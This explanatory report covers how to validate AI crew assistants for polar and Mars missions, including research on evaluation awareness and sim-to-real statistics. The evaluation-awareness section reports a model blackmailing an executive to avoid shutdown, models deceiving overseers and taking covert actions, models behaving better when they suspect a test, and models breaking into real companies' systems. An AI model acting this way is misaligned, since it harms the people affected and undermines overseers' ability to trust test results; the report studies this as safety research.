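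Training on data from daily life avoids some of the gap between laboratory and field. *Pulse-PPG* (2025) describes a general model for optical pulse sensors that was trained on field recordings. The paper acknowledges that the recordings came from a single study, which used a commercial model to obtain people's stress ratings.

A small amount of labelled field data can help a lot. When Liu and Ning briefly retrained their neural network on data from other people in the target dataset, its average score rose from 0.22 to 0.41, about the same as models built on that dataset from the start. A polar station could use data from earlier winters this way, but the first crew to Mars would have no predecessors. The benefit also depends on good labels. Adding labelled data from eight of the 15 nurses improved the score for the others by only about 0.03.

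Another approach is to compare each person with their own normal state. People differ in how fast they speak and how much they sweat, so a personal baseline should prevent some errors. *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection* (Oliver and Dakshit, 2025) found that results on the WESAD dataset changed a lot when the training data included the person being tested. But each person took part in only one session, so the model may have learned what that person was like on that day.

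A crew monitor would need the baseline to hold for months. If it keeps the baseline from week one, it may treat the whole crew's flat speech in month eight as an emergency, but if it updates the baseline continuously, it may miss a gradual decline. Suppose an engineer speaks 1% less each week. After six months she speaks almost a quarter less than when she arrived, yet a monitor that compares her with herself four weeks earlier finds a drop of only about 4%. Keeping both baselines would reveal the decline, but someone would still have to decide whether it was a problem.

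The system could also abstain, or give no answer, when it is unsure. This is sensible when a sensor is loose or a recording is inaudible. It works less well when the decision depends on the system's own confidence estimates, which can be wrong in a new setting. In the nurse study, the two models' predicted probabilities of stress differed from its actual frequency by an average of 24 and 38 percentage points. One detector that Liu and Ning tested ranked stressed periods above calm ones fairly well, yet classified 97% of the calm periods as stressed. A new threshold might have corrected much of this error, but abstaining in borderline cases would not have been enough.

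A monitor that abstains when the data look unfamiliar is safer, but it could leave the crew without help when they need it most. Even in WESAD, the detectors tested by Kwon, Yoon and colleagues did no better than chance during the most active periods, so a monitor that abstains would ignore such data. It would therefore report nothing during a fire on a spacecraft, when everyone would be moving fast.

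## Does an AI behave the same when it can tell that the crisis is staged?

AI models can often tell a test from real use, and in several experiments they behaved differently when they took a situation to be a test. Some behaved more safely than they probably would in the field, while others became less likely to refuse harmful requests when nothing seemed to be at stake. In 2026, models also mistook real companies' computers for part of an exercise and broke into them. All of this evidence comes from office work, programming and invented dilemmas rather than from isolated, confined and extreme environments.

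### How a scenario gives itself away

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A developer might stage the water quarrel for the galley assistant by having the engineer demand, in his first message, that it lock the doctor out of the habitat. The assistant controls the door, everyone else is asleep, and a meter reading on the screen proves that the doctor took nothing. This is too tidy and dramatic for a real quarrel, which would have unfinished sentences, an interruption about dinner and a meter that nobody had read for a week. It also leaves only one decent choice. A model that recognises the test may refuse because a tester would want it to, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it would do if a tired commander gave it an ambiguous order about a door.

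Automated tests have similar flaws. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used Petri, a tool in which one language model simulates the user and computer system that another model interacts with. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Petri could produce suspiciously convenient software tools, obviously fake output and unrealistic users.

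Souly and colleagues distinguish between an environment that looks fake and a task that a model would rarely get outside a test. Better staging helps only with the environment. In scenarios about AI misconduct at work, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked. A perfect copy of the galley might therefore not help if the engineer asks for something no crew member would.

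Some apparent awareness of being tested is only recognition of a format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 0.68 at telling tests from real conversations, where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.51 when the researchers mixed the formats so that an exam-like layout no longer indicated a test.

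### Recognising a test and saying so

A model can recognise a test without saying so, or say so without acting on it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured recognition by showing 12 models 746 transcripts of tests and real conversations and asking which were which. The probability that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Because the researchers asked directly, these figures don't measure how often models wonder unprompted whether a conversation is a test.

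Souly and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and measured how often the models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering and 26.5% when it did not. The figures for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 were 17.1% and 12.7%.

Measured rates of evaluation awareness vary greatly with the test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, reports that Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion 10% to 15% of the time in behavioural audits, but Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during its training. Both figures refer to awareness that the model stated. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a test of AI misconduct.

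A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a developer can't treat the lack of any mention as proof that the model believed the scenario. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a pattern in the internal activity of each of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the pattern barely predicted which answers did. Because the prompts came from different collections, the pattern may partly reflect their format.

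A test can become unusable when a model's outputs often mention that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. According to the card, an outside evaluator declined to assess the model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Does recognition change what a model does?

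The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025). In one scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it said it was being tested.

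This is a large difference, but it doesn't prove that belief caused the behaviour. The researchers did not assign the belief, and the same chain of reasoning produced both the statement and the decision. The model may have been more likely to call the situation real in runs where it had already started to move towards blackmail.

Apollo Research and OpenAI came closer to testing whether awareness of a test changes behavior in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. In tests unlike the training, OpenAI's o3 went from a covert action rate of 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions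 and that its absence increased them. They could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

Later results conflict. Jonnalagadda (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added sentences about being tested to the reasoning of open models, or removed them, with limited effect on behaviour. The company Goodfire and UK AISI, in work summarised in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, concluded that stating awareness of a test makes models score as safer than they are. The models and tests differed, which may explain the disagreement. Removing such a sentence also may not remove the model's recognition that it is being tested, since the two were only weakly linked in the models that Heidari and colleagues studied.

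Other researchers vary what the model is told. Nayan and colleagues gave one small model 2,587 pairs of requests, one presented as real and the other as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the request was hypothetical. Compliance hardly changed, because an increase in ambiguous answers made up for most of the drop in refusals.

They also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% when told the situation was real, and 13.2% when told a grader would assess the answer. Both statements lowered compliance, so a drop alone does not show whether a model is responding to the prospect of real consequences or of being graded. Hypothetical wording had little effect on most models, but it raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

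A model's behaviour can also depend on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B's compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits. An assistant might likewise carry out a dangerous order during a fire exercise because it thinks the exercise is a test of obedience. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's awareness of a test always makes the results look too favourable.

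### ConflictBench: dilemmas under time pressure

Most of these tests require only one answer, but a crisis in a habitat would require a series of decisions. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 150 text adventures that unfold over several turns, with optional video of the consequences. Each sets an AI's goals or survival against human interests. In one, pressure is rising in a factory with workers inside, and the AI can prevent an explosion only by diverting power in a way that destroys its own system.

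The AI chooses one action per turn from a fixed set and must finish before time runs out. To save a crowd by crashing a vehicle into a barrier, for example, it has to check the barrier, disable a safety lock and adjust the steering before the remaining distance reaches zero. An AI could try to protect people and still fail because it planned badly, so the researchers scored its intentions separately from the outcome. A GPT-5 judge read its reasoning and actions and decided whether it had consistently put human interests first. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 89 of 100 runs.

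The table gives the percentage of runs that passed this check with video, and the scores on the older single-question test from which Zhao and colleagues developed the scenarios.

| Model | Own survival against human safety | Sharing scarce resources | Deceiving overseers | Average | Single-question test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 61.5 | 75.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 70.2 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 91.4 |
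| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 86.3 | 72.3 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 84.3 | 51.1 | 26.9 | 54.1 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5 | 53.2 | 11.5 | 46.4 | 84.8 |

A developer relying on the single-question test would have preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5, but GPT-5 did better over several turns. GPT-5 also wrote the scenarios and judged the runs, which might have favoured it, but it also had the best results on final outcomes, which did not depend on the judge. Failures occurred at step 5.28 on average, so a test that stopped after the first reply would have missed most of them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the longer interaction, although the new scenarios also differed from the old questions in wording and format.

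In a further test, the researchers kept up the pressure after a model had chosen to sacrifice itself. GPT-5 reversed its decision in 40.0% of cases with text alone and 48.7% with video of the damage. GPT-4o did so in 7.9% of cases with text alone and 44.7% with video. Each percentage comes from only about 40 cases.

Some of this resembles life in a habitat, where a crew assistant might have to divide limited power between its own computers and the heating, or report a mistake that could lead mission control to switch it off. The reversals are a reason to test whether the assistant keeps to such a decision for hours. But ConflictBench leaves out social negotiation, so it has nothing like the quarrel between the engineer and the doctor, and its scenarios are too short to include months of shared history.

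The scenarios also have many features that can reveal a test. They are dramatic, the right choice is usually clear, and the list of permitted actions resembles a game. The scores do not distinguish a model that believed the factory was about to explode from one that treated the scenario as fiction. A model that recognised a test might sacrifice itself to earn a good mark, or deceive its overseers because that makes a better story.

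### Real emergencies mistaken for exercises

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to find hidden data in a fictional network and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, involving three models, in which the error led to a break-in.

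Published accounts say that models mistook real systems for part of a test. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that in two of these runs the model noted that the target seemed real but reasoned that it must still be part of the exercise. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic as saying that in most cases the models held "a false belief about whether the environment was real".

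Not every model made this mistake. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that it had reached a real system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the Opus 4.7 incident was the only one in which a model carried on after concluding that the environment was probably real. In the OpenAI incident that prompted the review, by contrast, the models broke out of an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw. That alone is no evidence that they mistook a real system for a simulated one.

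Models also mistake everyday work for a test. When Li and colleagues asked six models to classify real programming sessions, about half of the answers were "evaluation". The question may have suggested a test, so models probably make this mistake less often when nobody asks.

Drills make this error more dangerous for a crew. Suppose a station holds two fire drills a month and has one real fire in ten years. Of 241 alarms, 240 are drills, so an assistant might learn to treat every alarm as a drill. Without other information, responding as if the fire were real is worthwhile when ignoring a real fire would do more than 240 times as much harm as responding to a drill. Waking the crew easily meets that standard, but cutting off a module's air supply might not, because it could kill someone during a drill.

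The crew could tell the assistant when a drill begins and ends, but the models in the cybersecurity tests had also been told that their environment was simulated. A safer rule would let physical evidence override the announcement, so that the assistant treats smoke detected during a drill as real. The crew would also need an agreed phrase meaning that something real has happened.

Analog missions create the same problem for weeks or months at a time, because developers may tell the assistant that it is on Mars. If such an assistant had been in the HI-SEAS dome when a crew member got an electric shock, it might have ruled out an ambulance because none could reach Mars. Researchers could check whether the assistant stops acting as if it were on Mars when someone is really hurt. No known study has tested whether a crew assistant can tell a drill from an emergency.

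### Making staged crises harder to recognise

One remedy is to build scenarios from records of real use. Souly and colleagues had a language model summarise tasks from logs of their own staff working with Claude Code, a programming assistant, then ran those tasks again in a simulated environment. When shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

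That success was limited to ordinary tasks. When the simulated task offered an opportunity for sabotage, the models again thought it looked more like a test than real work did. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that, in a later round with newer models, every model could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. A developer with galley recordings would probably face the same difficulty, because ordinary conversation would be easy to copy but a threat to cut off someone's water would still stand out.

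Logs also carry traces of the assistant that helped produce them. One technique is to remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the original model still affected how test-like the conversation seemed, even after they replaced the last nine messages. Souly and colleagues took all their real sessions from Sonnet 4.5, but each model judged simulated sessions that it had produced itself, so differences in style may have affected their comparison.

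A second remedy is to have scenarios rated for realism. Sonnet 4.5 judged sessions from the original Petri more test-like than those from the improved version 74% of the time, and comparisons like this are useful for choosing between two designs. But a model's rating is reliable only if the model answers honestly, and Li and colleagues point out that nobody has checked whether it does. People who have wintered at a station could also rate the scenarios, although what convinces them may not convince a model. If the developer keeps only the scenarios in which the model never mentions a test, the model may still have recognised some of them as tests without saying so.

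Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Developers who rent a commercial model would not have the access this requires. Such methods may also not transfer between models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* took four of them from Anthropic's work and tried them on another company's model, where only one transferred. That one changed the model's harmfulness as well as its awareness of being tested.

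The most direct check is to compare an assistant's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion need not invalidate a test if the same task would arouse as much suspicion in the field. A real quarrel over water might also look staged to the assistant, so a staged one could still be a fair test. The developer could compare the assistant's replies to something that occurs in both settings, such as a complaint about noise. If it is more patient with staged complaints than with real ones, its good results in staged emergencies are doubtful too. Matching replies would be reassuring about complaints, but a threat to someone's life might still look like a test.

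## How can one check that a simulated safety result holds in the field?

A developer can repeat some of the simulated scenarios with real people and use the differences in the results to correct the safety rate estimated in simulation. The correction is reliable only if those scenarios are a fair sample of what crews will face, which they usually aren't for a new kind of mission. Studies have measured how well the correction works for robots and self-driving cars, but not for crews in isolated, confined and extreme environments. The developer can also test the assistant on records of past incidents, or run it in the field without showing anyone its advice.

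### Stating the claim and its assumptions

Suppose the galley assistant handled 94% of 2,000 simulated quarrels safely. To turn this into a claim about the field, the developer has to specify the version of the assistant, the crews, the situations and the meaning of "safe". The claim might be that at least 90% of the disputes in which version 3 speaks during a winter at a 12-person station will end safely. A dispute could count as safe if nobody is hurt or denied water, and a doctor and two former station leaders find nothing dangerous in the assistant's advice. The developer should settle this definition before seeing any results, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a borderline remark was harmless.

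*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), a robotics paper, defines the task as estimating how well a fixed system performs in a particular real environment. The assistant's version therefore matters, because the paper does not justify applying an estimate for one version to an updated one.

The 94% supports the claim only if several assumptions hold. Real crew members would have to give the assistant about as much information as the simulated ones did, and follow its advice about as often. The mix of disputes would have to be roughly the same. Judges would have to apply the same standard to real and simulated transcripts, and the assistant must not have behaved better because it recognised a test. The developer can list these assumptions and try to check each one. For example, station logs might show the mix of disputes, and judges could score transcripts without knowing which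 came from real people.

NASA has a formal procedure for keeping this kind of record. Its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), or NASA-STD-7009B, sets uniform practices for designing, developing and using models. According to the engineering software company ESRD, the standard requires teams to report a model's credibility on a scale from 0 to 4, with separate assessments of the model's capability and its results. In the accompanying handbook, NASA (2026) added guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

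Such a report could show that nobody had compared a simulated crew with a real one. It could also show that version records were missing. Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a software company's guide, says that the tools and software libraries behind a model need version control. A simulated crew that runs on a rented language model might change whenever the provider updates that model, and a developer who had not recorded the version could not repeat the test.

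A station manager cannot tell from the credibility scores how often the assistant will give dangerous advice. The scores are ordinal, so a 4 does not mean that a model is twice as accurate as one that scores 2. Each project also sets its own acceptance criteria, subject to approval by a NASA technical authority, so meeting them does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

### Running paired trials

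A paired trial runs the same scenario once in simulation and once with real people. The developer could draw 40 of the simulated quarrels at random and have volunteers in a habitat act them out with the same assistant. The draw has to be random because a developer who picked the quarrels easiest to stage would probably leave out the worst ones.

Comparing one simulated run with one real run may be noisy, since both people and language models can respond differently the second time. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had this problem with a robot arm that picked up objects. For each real starting position, they ran 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions and averaged the scores. A developer could run each simulated quarrel 20 times and compare the share of safe endings with what happened among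 the volunteers.

Volunteers acting out a quarrel in a habitat are still in a simulation. Comparing them with a simulated crew can therefore show how far the two groups differ, but not how far the volunteers differ from people halfway through a polar winter.

The developer could instead start with a real event and build a matching simulation. *Sim2Val* (2025) did this for self-driving cars, using logs from real roads to reconstruct 138 episodes at intersections and 75 on curvy roads. For a real quarrel, someone would describe the situation just before the assistant first spoke, and a simulated crew would continue from there. The person writing the description should not know how the quarrel ended, or the validation could again be circular.

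### Measuring agreement

One way to check is to measure the correlation between simulated and real scores across several systems. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation models on a wheeled robot in a laboratory room and in a 3D scan of the same room. They made 810 runs, half of them real. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, because nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation but varied widely in reality.

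The main cause was a fault in the simulator. Simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them, while the real robot stopped, and the models had learned to use the sliding as a shortcut. After the researchers turned sliding off and tested different amounts of random movement error, the correlation rose to 0.844. They chose the settings that gave the best match on these same runs, so a new room would have been a fairer test. The 95% interval is also wide, from roughly 0.4 to 0.97, because there were only nine models.

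An assistant could exploit a simulated crew in much the same way, by relying on simulated engineers who calm down whatever it says.

Even a perfect correlation does not mean that the simulated failure rates are right. Suppose a developer compares three versions of the assistant:

| Version | Unsafe episodes in simulation | Unsafe episodes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 8% |
| B | 2% | 12% |
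| C | 4% | 20% |

The simulator ranks the versions correctly, and the correlation is exactly 1 because the points lie on a straight line. But the real failure rates are five to eight times the simulated ones. The developer would correctly choose version A, but a station manager who expected one unsafe episode in 100 would get eight.

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *SimFoundry*, a robotics study. They built simulated scenes from videos of real ones and compared three robot control systems on storing a marker. The systems succeeded in 48%, 60% and 32% of real attempts, but only 4%, 20% and 0% of simulated ones. The simulator ranked the systems correctly, with a correlation of 0.915, but understated every success rate by at least 32 percentage points. When the task was to put a marker in a cup, the simulated rates for all five systems tested were within 8 points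 of the real ones. A developer therefore has to compare the simulated and real rates as well as check the correlation.

If the aim is only to choose the safer system, the developer can measure how badly the simulator gets the order wrong. To calculate the mean maximum rank violation, the developer finds the largest gap in real rates between each system and any system the simulator misordered it with, then averages these gaps. The result would be 2.7 points if the simulator swapped versions A and B, and 10.7 if it reversed the whole order. A mix-up between two nearly equal systems counts as a small error, which makes sense because choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

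Calibration error, which Zhou and colleagues include in their User-Sim Index, compares the simulated and real safety rates at each level of difficulty. Suppose half the scenarios are easy and half are hard. The assistant is safe in 98% of the easy scenarios in simulation and 90% in reality, and in 60% of the hard ones in simulation and 68% in reality. The overall rate is 79% in both settings, but the calibration error is 8 points.

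A simulator that matches reality under one condition also may not match it under another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot control systems in three simulators and in reality. One simulator, VLA-Arena, ranked the systems in their real-world order when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when they changed the lighting and other aspects of appearance. Rearranging objects hurt performance most in VLA-Arena, whereas unfamiliar objects hurt it most in reality. Tests with a simulated crew might similarly lead a developer to focus on background noise when the assistant's main weakness in the field is coping with tired people who leave out information.

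A system can also succeed at similar rates in simulation and in the field while behaving differently. In *X2Real* (2026), a robot put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but it used different movements in the two settings. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 for general handling tasks and 0.74 across all tasks. An assistant might end a simulated quarrel by explaining the meter reading, but end a real one by irritating both people until they leave the room. Judges who recorded only whether the shouting stopped would count both as successes.

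### Correcting the simulated rate

Paired trials can also correct the simulated rate. The method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the average from many cheap simulations and adds the average difference between reality and simulation in the pairs:

Estimated field rate = average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) in the pairs

Suppose 94% of the 2,000 simulated episodes were safe. The developer ran 40 further episodes both in simulation and in the field, and 37 were safe in simulation and 32 in the field. All five episodes with different results were safe in simulation and unsafe in the field. The average difference is −5/40, or −12.5 percentage points, so the estimated safe rate in the field is 94 − 12.5 = 81.5%.

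The uncertainty comes from both sets of data:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ number of pairs + variance of the simulated scores ÷ number of simulations)

Here the variance is about 0.109 for the differences and about 0.056 for the simulated scores. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.109/40 + 0.056/2,000), or about 10 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 92%. The 40 real trials alone would give 80% plus or minus 12 points.

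The 2,000 simulations therefore help only a little, since about 58 real trials alone would give an equally narrow interval. Running two million simulations instead would reduce the margin by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 40 pairs. The corrected result also doesn't support the developer's claim that at least 90% of disputes will end safely, although the uncorrected 94% would have seemed to.

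How the simulated and real results differ from episode to episode matters as much as the totals. Suppose again that 37 episodes were safe in simulation and 32 in reality, but that the three unsafe in simulation were all safe with real people. The results would then disagree on 11 episodes, eight safe only in simulation and three safe only in reality. The estimate would still be 81.5%, but the margin would grow to about 16 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the simulations.

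This formula is only approximate with so few disagreements, and it fails badly when there are none. If all 40 pairs had agreed, it would give a margin of about one point, even though 40 agreements cannot rule out disagreement in several percent of episodes. Badithela and colleagues use a more cautious calculation that is valid for small samples.

### How much real testing it saves

In the robot-arm study, Badithela and colleagues took a system trained only to pick up a tomato and tested it on about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% interval was 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. Using simulations reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than 25%. The reduction was just over 20% for a second system, whose simulated and real scores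 had a correlation of 0.59.

The benefit of adding simulation disappeared when the researchers left out the hardest starting position. The second system then did well with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the remaining failures. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and the corrected intervals were no narrower than those from real trials alone. This is a concern for safety testing because an assistant that is nearly always safe has few failures for a simulator to predict.

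These correlations compare scenarios for a single system, while those of Kadian and colleagues compare systems. The corrected interval narrows only if the simulator can predict which quarrels a given assistant will handle badly. A simulator could be unable to do this and still be good at identifying the safest of three assistants.

Simulation can replace many more real trials when it follows reality closely. For one measure, how close a car came to the nearest object at an intersection, *Sim2Val* used 138 pairs and 781 further simulations to get an estimate as precise as one from 807 real episodes. The correlation was 0.995, which is probably out of reach for a simulated quarrel. *Sim2Val* also used a different correction, control variates. When Badithela and colleagues tried a method of that kind, its intervals sometimes contained the true value less often than they should have.

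Other researchers have since used the approach. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies a version of the estimator to delicate handling tasks, and the review *Physical AI* (2026) notes that raw simulated success rates cannot provide a valid interval for real performance. Large sets of real trials are also becoming available for comparison. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated results and those of 752 real attempts to pick up objects. Its results for opening and closing things, which had fewer real attempts, are less certain. No polar station could provide enough real conflicts for a comparison of this size.

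### Why a new mission breaks the correction

The correction assumes that the pairs, the extra simulations and the field episodes are all independent random samples from the same population of situations. This is hard to achieve even when the objects involved are as simple as toy vegetables. Badithela and colleagues lacked a large collection of objects that existed both physically and as 3D models, so they took most of their extra simulated objects from another source and removed those without a real counterpart.

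Quarrels within one crew may also not be independent, because one stubborn person could affect them all. Forty quarrels among the same four people therefore provide less information than 40 in different crews, and the true margin would be wider than 10 points.

A new mission changes the population of disputes. Suppose the developer collected the pairs at a station with daily contact with home, and the assistant then goes to Mars. If 30% of the disputes there are of a kind absent from the pairs, such as a quarrel during a radio blackout, nobody knows how to correct the simulated rate for them. Even if 81.5% of the other disputes are safe, as before, the overall rate could be anywhere from 57% to 87%, depending on how many of the new disputes are safe, and simulating more blackouts would not narrow this range.

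If the new mission only changes how common familiar disputes are, the developer can reweight the pairs to match. The developer can also compare the simulated scores of the paired episodes with those of the rest. In the example, 92.5% of the paired episodes were safe in simulation, close to the 94% for the rest. If only 70% had been safe, the pairs would clearly not have been a fair sample. But this check compares only simulated scores, so it would not reveal whether a Mars crew responds differently to the same advice.

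### Replaying past incidents

A developer can test the assistant on records of real incidents. The developer stops the record at each point where the crew had to decide something, gives the assistant only what the crew knew then, and asks for its advice. Experts then score the advice without knowing how the incident ended.

In the electric shock case at HI-SEAS, for example, the first stop would come just after the shock, when the crew had to choose whether to ask for advice or an ambulance. The second would come when the injured person got worse. An assistant that recommended waiting at both stops would fail even if it was polite.

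An actual test would need unpublished records, because The Atlantic's account of this incident may be in the model's training data. An independent group could hold the records, run the test and return only the scores, which would also protect the crew's privacy. Each record is useful only once, because developers who learn why the assistant failed will change it to pass that test.

Replaying an old incident can show whether the assistant recognises a real emergency from incomplete information, and whether its first advice is dangerous. It cannot show what would have happened if the crew had followed that advice. The assistant was absent from the original incident, so once its advice differs from what the crew did, the rest of the record describes a different course of events. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) avoids this difficulty by testing forecasts against what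 later happened while the system in question was in use.

Incident records also leave out most ordinary events, because people report fires and injuries but rarely an argument that ended after ten minutes. An assistant that treated every raised voice as an emergency could score very well on a test made up only of real emergencies, so the developer should also include recordings of uneventful days.

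### Silent running

In silent running, the assistant works in the field with real data, but its advice goes into a log that the crew does not see. This tests how it handles the station's noise, missing sensor data and long quiet periods. A week of logs would be enough to identify a stress detector that gives six false alarms a day, like the one in the earlier example, before the crew had learned to ignore it.

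The developer needs an independent account of events to tell false alarms from correct ones. Crew members could rate the day's tensions every evening, and researchers could compare the ratings with the log after the winter. Some people will under-report conflict, so an alarm without a matching rating is not always false.

Silent running also provides a baseline for what happens without the assistant. If 70% of quarrels at a station die down within an hour while the assistant is silent, and the same share do when it speaks, it has probably contributed nothing. Simulations with overly agreeable users are a poor source for this baseline.

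The method cannot show whether the advice works, because nobody hears it. It also tests only the assistant's first remark in a quarrel, since there is no reply for it to answer. The crew still have to consent to being recorded, so they may argue somewhere else. If the log contains a correct warning that someone is in danger, withholding it would be indefensible. The developer therefore needs a rule for when to pass a warning to the crew, and on a distant spacecraft the system would have to apply that rule without waiting for someone on Earth to read the log.

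### Extending use in stages

After these tests, the developer can introduce the assistant to crews gradually. Rahill and colleagues recommend testing onboard support tools with people in a laboratory first, then in a realistic analog mission. A trial at a polar station could come next, beginning with silent running. The assistant might then answer questions about equipment, later advise one person in private about disputes, and only after that speak up during a quarrel. Each step exposes the crew to a new kind of mistake, so good results at one step don't justify skipping the next.

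The developer should decide in advance what result would justify each step. One approach is to require a better result in simulation than in the field. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) calls the difference between the two requirements the simulation margin. In the worked example, the real result was 12.5 points worse than the simulated one. If that gap stayed the same, a perfect simulated score would mean only 87.5% safe episodes in the field. No margin could then support a claim of 90%, and the developer would have to improve the assistant's results with real people.

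The same paper divides the gap between simulation and reality into differences in the starting conditions and differences in how the situation changes after each action. In a quarrel, the starting conditions are how tired and angry people are when the assistant first speaks, and the changes are how they respond to each remark. Station records and silent running can provide evidence about the starting conditions, but only conversations with real people can provide evidence about their responses.

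Repeated checking is another problem, because an ordinary 95% interval is valid for only one look at the data. If the developer checks after every dispute and moves to the next stage as soon as the results look good, an unsafe assistant will sometimes advance by luck. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* uses a type of bound that stays valid however often someone checks it. Its margin is usually wider, so the developer usually has to observe more disputes before the assistant can advance.

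When the assistant mishandles a dispute, the developer should return it to an earlier stage and test the correction on that dispute and on others, both in the same crew and in a different one. *Physical AI* gives the similar example of a robot that failed to open a drawer. After retraining the robot, its developers would test it on other drawers at the same site and elsewhere.

A first Mars crew could not complete every stage before launch, because nobody would have lived through that mission before, but some stages could take place on the way. In the first weeks, the ship would be close enough for people on Earth to read the log and reply within seconds or minutes. The assistant could therefore start in silent running and take on more as the crew and mission control saw how it performed. By the time a reply took ten minutes or more, they would have months of evidence from the actual crew,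 though perhaps none from a serious quarrel.

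## How much field evidence does a safety claim need?

To show that an AI assistant makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 1,000 days, its developer would need about 3,000 days of use by a crew without such a mistake. NASA's HERA habitat would take nearly 17 years to provide that many days. Staged trials can reduce the number of days needed, but only records from real crews can show how often serious conflicts happen, and those records are incomplete. The incident rates in this section come from spacecraft and Antarctic stations. The statistical methods come mostly from medicine, and no known trial has applied them to an assistant that a crew is using.

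### What a clean record proves

A crew-day is one crew living in the environment for one day, whatever the number of its members. If an assistant fails at a constant rate of λ times per crew-day, the chance of seeing no failure in T crew-days is

Chance of no failure = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = 3.0, so

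Upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ T

Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed at surgeons in particular, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The reminder advises surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

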